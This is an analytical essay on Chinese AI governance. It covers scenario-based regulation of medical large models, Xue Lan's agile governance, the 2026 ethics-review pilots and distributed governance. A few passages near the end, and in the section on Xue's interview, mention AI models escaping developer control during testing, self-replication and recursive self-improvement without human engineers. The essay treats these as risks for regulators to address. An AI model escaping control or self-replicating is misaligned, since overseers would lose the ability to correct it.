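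The closest test of scenario policy uses China's pioneering zones for AI applications, where the 2022 document called for trials organised around scenarios. Zhong Juan and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能应用与企业客户配置多元化*, treat the zones as a natural experiment and find that AI use helped companies diversify their customers, mostly by winning new ones or selling more to small existing ones. This benefits companies that depend on a few large buyers. The study doesn't show that working in scenarios produced better AI, which Li and Chen's fourth link requires. A direct test would compare similar cities that opened similar scenarios at different times and check whether the resulting products sold elsewhere.

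### Xue Lan's account of the industry's rise

Xue Lan co-wrote a different explanation of how China's AI industry grew. Yu, Liang and Xue (2022), in *A data-driven global innovation system approach*, treat data as a basic resource of the industry and argue that China's loose institutions made it much easier to obtain data, build a market and win acceptance for AI. Entrepreneurs and large digital platforms then connected knowledge and capital to the Chinese market. In its Chinese summary of the paper, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG calls AI a "market-anchored" innovation system, which roughly means that knowledge moves easily between countries but products have to suit a local market.

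This fits the emphasis on scenarios quite well, because companies find scenarios in local markets. But Yu and colleagues give more weight to companies and permissive rules than to national missions, which are the first of Li and Chen's links. Yu and colleagues' paper first appeared in August 2021, and regulators cracked down on internet companies that year, so "loose" describes the period when the industry emerged better than the period that followed.

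Yu and colleagues also find that whoever controls the data gains power to shape the industry's institutions. This complicates scenario policy, because a hospital that opens its records to one developer may get a useful product but also gives that developer an advantage over every later competitor.

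## Governing AI by where it is used, and balancing development with safety

In their paper on medical large models, Chen and Kong discuss the rules a hospital needs when it opens its records to a developer. They argue that governing by scenario has become a trend because people use large models in so many settings, but that there is too little theory or practical guidance on how to classify the scenarios or apply this approach within a single industry.

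Sorting matters because a rule strict enough for software that looks for tumours would be absurd for software that tells patients where to park.

### Sorting medical uses

Chen and Kong classify scenarios by area of application and by depth of use, which is roughly how far the model is involved in the work itself. They then compare several cases and group them into types to find out what holds large models back in each scenario.

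The table below illustrates how the axes might work, but its placements and bottlenecks are not Chen and Kong's. Two of the uses, help with diagnosis and quality checks on scans, come from a 2024 list of AI scenarios by China's National Health Commission, which lists them separately. The third is a chatbot that tells patients which department to book.

| Use | Area | Depth | Possible technical bottleneck | Possible non-technical bottleneck |
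|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment guidance | Patient services | Shallow | Patients describe symptoms vaguely | Departments don't keep their schedules up to date |
| Checking scan quality | Imaging | Medium | Scanners differ between hospitals | Technicians have to change their routine |
| Diagnostic support | Imaging | Deep | Developers have few labelled scans of rare diseases | Nobody has settled who answers for a missed tumour |

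The two imaging uses show that the area alone isn't enough to judge risk. Both involve the same department and the same pictures, but a mistake in one usually means a repeat scan, while a mistake in the other could kill the patient. Even a use with little depth can be dangerous. A chatbot that directs patients to departments is barely involved in clinical work, but if it sends someone with chest pain to the skin clinic, that patient could die.

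Chen and Kong find both technical and non-technical bottlenecks. Some patterns are common to all the scenarios, but the bottlenecks take different forms in each. The two scholars call for high-quality datasets, breakthroughs in basic algorithms and key technologies, and rules tailored to how society uses the models. Only the last is regulation in the ordinary English sense. A ministry could follow much of the advice by spending money, which is consistent with Chen's work on industrial policy.

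In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) describes non-technical obstacles to adopting AI. Xue recalls reports from several years ago that AI could read medical images more accurately than doctors, but hospitals still had to settle who would take responsibility when lives were at stake. Californian officials also told Xue that self-driving lorries were technically ready for motorways, but that they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions objected. Xue compares what AI still lacks, such as liability rules, audits and certification, to the traffic laws and driving licences that cars needed before they could change society.

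The weakness of a two-axis scheme is that it creates many combinations. Ten areas and three depths already make 30, and officials would have to decide which of them need their own rules. If Chen's earlier theory of consensus is right, each rule that involves several agencies would also require another negotiation.

### Scenarios, risk tiers and rules for models

Scenario-based governance (场景治理) means setting rules and support according to where people use an AI system. A risk-tier system groups uses by how much harm they could do. The European Union's AI Act works largely this way, so it can impose many of the same requirements on software that helps diagnose patients and software that screens job applicants. Under scenario-based governance, officials would treat the two separately, because a hospital and a hiring office need different data and have different ways of catching mistakes.

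The two approaches overlap considerably, since regulators usually judge risk by the use and can also set tiers within a scenario. Both differ more from rules on the model itself, which apply before anyone has chosen a use. One such rule would be a duty to test whether a new model can help someone design a pathogen.

China already had rules for particular sectors before Chen and Kong wrote. In their 2024 draft report, I-AIIG and Alibaba Group list guidelines for registering AI medical devices, standards for AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment, and indicators of clinical quality. Rules like these fit large models poorly, because a hospital may buy a model to summarise records and then find doctors using it for diagnosis. Classifying by depth could help if the hospital has to reclassify the system when its use changes.

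### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". The English abstract and keywords of Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), *分布式 AI治理*, an article on "distributed" AI governance, use both translations.

Chinese regulation often deals with people's safety and political order together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from China's industry ministry (MIIT). Under the draft, the centre explains, ethics committees must confirm that a technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. When officials speak of balancing "development and safety" (发展与安全), "safety" could therefore mean protecting patients from a bad diagnosis, networks from hackers or the party from criticism.

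Safety can relate to development in several ways. It can be a limit, with some uses forbidden even if they work and people want them. It can be a condition, with a use allowed once the developer has shown that it is safe. Or a lack of good safety rules can hold back development, as poor data and weak algorithms do.

Chen and Kong are closest to the bottleneck view. They look for what holds back the development of medical models, and their remedies include tailored rules as well as datasets and algorithms. In medicine this is often much the same as treating safety as a condition, because a cautious hospital won't use a diagnostic model until it is clear who is liable. Their position is also compatible with the limit view, since tailored rules could include a ban.

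The views diverge when an unsafe product is already popular. If lonely people become dependent on a chatbot they enjoy using, for example, nothing is slowing its adoption, so looking for bottlenecks won't reveal the problem. This is a gap in the approach, although it is less serious in hospitals, where professionals mediate between the product and the patient.

None of this shows how much, if at all, Chen worries about catastrophic risk. A paper about medical models is poor evidence of that, even though the project that funded it has "risk prevention" in its title.

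### Xue Lan on agile governance and severe risk

Xue has said much more about severe risk, but his best-known idea in this field is agile governance, in which officials introduce regulation quickly and revise it as the technology and its risks become clearer. In a conversation with the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, recorded in Dalian in 2026 (Kuo, *Agile Governance*), Xue contrasts this with the usual process, in which officials review all the evidence, try to close every gap and consult experts and stakeholders. The AI they set out to regulate has changed by the time they finish.

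Xue explained the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders at a public meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. According to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue wants regulators to act quickly even if the rules have some gaps, since they can update them later. He also wants officials and companies to stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together. He thinks regulators should avoid heavy punishment when a nudge may work, except when there is a clear danger to the public interest.

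This works well for an appointment chatbot, because if patients keep ending up in the wrong department, the hospital can correct the system and the regulator can correct the rule. When harm is irreversible, such corrections come too late. Xue's exception for clear dangers helps only if the danger is clear in time, and at the same meeting he said uncertainty about AI risks was one reason international cooperation had been ineffective. Working with companies also requires them to tell regulators what they know, including information that could delay a product.

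The meeting was about existential risk, and the Chinese and American speakers issued a joint warning. Xue was more specific in a *People's Daily* interview that July, which appears in English as Pekingnology's *Let's Talk It Through* (2026). He divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems, and that a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers "must be avoided". Asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of such a cycle but neither endorsed nor rejected a pause.

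In an October essay on global AI governance, Xue wrote that safety is the precondition of development (安全是发展的前提). He pointed out that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could already find large-scale cybersecurity vulnerabilities by itself. Countries still lack shared tests and standards for such models, which Xue called a matter of survival. He proposed that countries recognise each other's safety tests and set up working groups on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on attacks against critical infrastructure, and on loss of control.

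Xue gave the July interview to the party's newspaper, and much of the October essay praises Xi Jinping's proposals and accuses technologically leading countries of disguising a technology blockade as governance. But Xue had already signed a warning about loss of control in an American journal in 2024, so this concern is probably sincere.

### The report by I-AIIG and Alibaba

Xue's institute, I-AIIG, has also published a report with Alibaba Group that has a quite different emphasis. The two organizations argue that "governing for development" is becoming an international consensus. In their view, unknown risks come from development and only development can solve them, so not developing is the greatest danger. They warn regulators against treating possible risks as if they were already real.

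The report lists two authors from Alibaba and two from I-AIIG, with two more people from the institute as reviewers. Xue isn't among them. Alibaba has an obvious interest in light regulation, although this doesn't make the argument wrong. The authors also take severe risk more seriously than their slogan suggests. They describe loss of control and misuse as the central international issue, and say that connecting poorly understood models to the physical world could have catastrophic consequences.

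Still, "safety is the precondition of development" puts safety and development in nearly the opposite order. The models improved enormously between 2024 and October 2026, which may explain some of the difference. The two texts may also differ simply because different people wrote them.

The report also challenges scenario policy. It argues that the market should decide most uses, and warns that "preset scenarios" (预设场景) could make the industry impatient for quick results. It described large models in 2024 as good at office work such as writing and internal search, but hardly present in core work such as medical diagnosis. A detailed classification of deep medical uses would have been mostly guesswork then.

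### The 2026 pilots

In April 2026, ten government departments issued a trial version of the ethics rules. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the reviews focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. They also cover how developers choose training data.

On 9 May, the industry ministry launched a pilot programme to test how such reviews could work in practice, in provincial-level regions that already had national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the reasons. The plans include specialist review bodies, more than five standards and a database of cases, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

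In a June interview excerpted in China Daily (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Tieyong said the pilots showed that governance was moving from broad principles to a "scenario-specific" stage. Zeng expects officials to set red lines in sectors close to daily life, learn from them, and extend what works to the rest of the industry. For example, a hospital pilot could establish when a doctor must check a model's answer, and a city could then apply a similar rule to social care.

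Regulation by use ought to work that way, but the pilots fit that description less well than Zeng suggests. The ministry chose regions rather than sectors, and the reviews cover research as well as finished products. The programme was also still at an early stage in August, when a vice minister said officials were organising several cities to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

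The separate "application pilot bases" scheme is closer to Chen and Kong's mixture of rules and support. Its more than 30 bases cover fields including manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare. They give companies access to application scenarios, test products in them and turn the results into standards, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). In Jinan, the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is building an industrial software base that will run 20 demonstration scenarios. The company presumably knows far more about factory software than a ministry does, but it also has a commercial interest in what becomes the standard.

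### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases a theory on this gap in knowledge. Jiang argues that regulators understand complicated scenarios much less well than the people and organisations in them, and that the technology changes far faster than central rules can be written. The EU spent more than three years on its AI Act, and ChatGPT appeared before the Act was finished.

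Jiang proposes distributed governance, in which companies, users and technical communities that share certain aims form groups, agree on rules and use technical tools to check that members follow them. One of Jiang's examples is Tencent's AI assistant, Yuanbao, whose user agreement in early 2025 gave Tencent a permanent and irrevocable licence to whatever users uploaded or generated. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March, without any public intervention by the government.

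This is an impressive result, but the case was unusually easy because anyone could read the agreement and unhappy users could switch to a competitor within minutes. A patient, by contrast, can't inspect the model behind a diagnosis and may not learn for years that it missed something.

If scenarios differ as much as Jiang thinks, a single rule for all of them will work badly, as Chen and Kong also believe. That supports scenario-based governance, but it also means officials may be the wrong people to write 30 different rules. Hospitals and medical associations could write them instead, though they have interests too. For example, the health commission's list includes lower labour costs for hospitals among the benefits of AI diagnosis, and a hospital that wants to save money may be too ready to let a model replace a second doctor.

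Jiang accepts that voluntary groups can't deal with everything. The government would still require transparency, punish serious abuse, and set stricter preventive rules for areas such as finance and the military. For ordinary models with many uses, Jiang thinks severe punishment matters more than strict prevention, as with kitchen knives and cars. That comparison fails if one misuse of a model could kill thousands of people, because punishment would come only after the deaths.

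### Dangers that arise before anyone uses the model

The main objection to governing AI by use is that a general model can be dangerous before it has any approved use. Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems. Thieves could steal it before release, or it could escape the developer's control during testing. Rules for using AI in hospitals would be irrelevant in both cases, and criminals wouldn't seek approval before using the model.

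Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued for earlier checks in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the *Science* article that Xue co-signed. They wanted regulators to make frontier developers give outside auditors full access from the start of a model's development. The auditors would look for abilities such as hacking, self-replication and making dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Tests can reveal these abilities but can't reliably rule them out, so Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to produce "safety cases", or structured arguments with evidence that the risks are acceptable, as aviation and medical-device companies already do.

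In May 2024, much of this was a warning about future systems, and the article says that AI at the time still lacked important capabilities. By October 2026, Xue could cite a model, Mythos, that had one of the abilities on the list. The objection is therefore much stronger than it was when governments first wrote rules for chatbots.

China's trial ethics measures cover research, so reviewers can look at a project before it becomes a product. The measures also require a second review by outside experts for systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, for algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and for highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at risk. But a general model that is good at hacking doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories.

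Governments can, however, combine rules for general models with rules for particular uses. A developer could test the general model once for hacking and weapons risks, while each hospital tests the finished system on its own patients and decides who signs the diagnosis. The 2024 article itself recommends concentrating on the few most powerful systems and sparing small, predictable models and low-risk uses. I-AIIG and Alibaba Group likewise describe "horizontal" rules on data and algorithms alongside "vertical" rules for medicine, transport and finance, and note that the EU addressed the risks of large models separately in its AI Act.

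This reply is a convincing defense of Chen and Kong, who ask how to govern large models within an industry. A hospital would need an answer to that question even if no model had dangerous capabilities. The objection refutes only the stronger claim that rules for each use are enough.

The rules are hard to combine, however, because a developer may update a model after a hospital has approved it, or the hospital may fine-tune the model and weaken the safeguards that the developer tested. Xue notices a similar problem among international bodies, and argues that adding layers of governance makes fragmentation worse unless each layer has rules for accepting the others' results. A Chinese health regulator would need the same kind of rule to decide when a developer's tests still apply to the system in the hospital.
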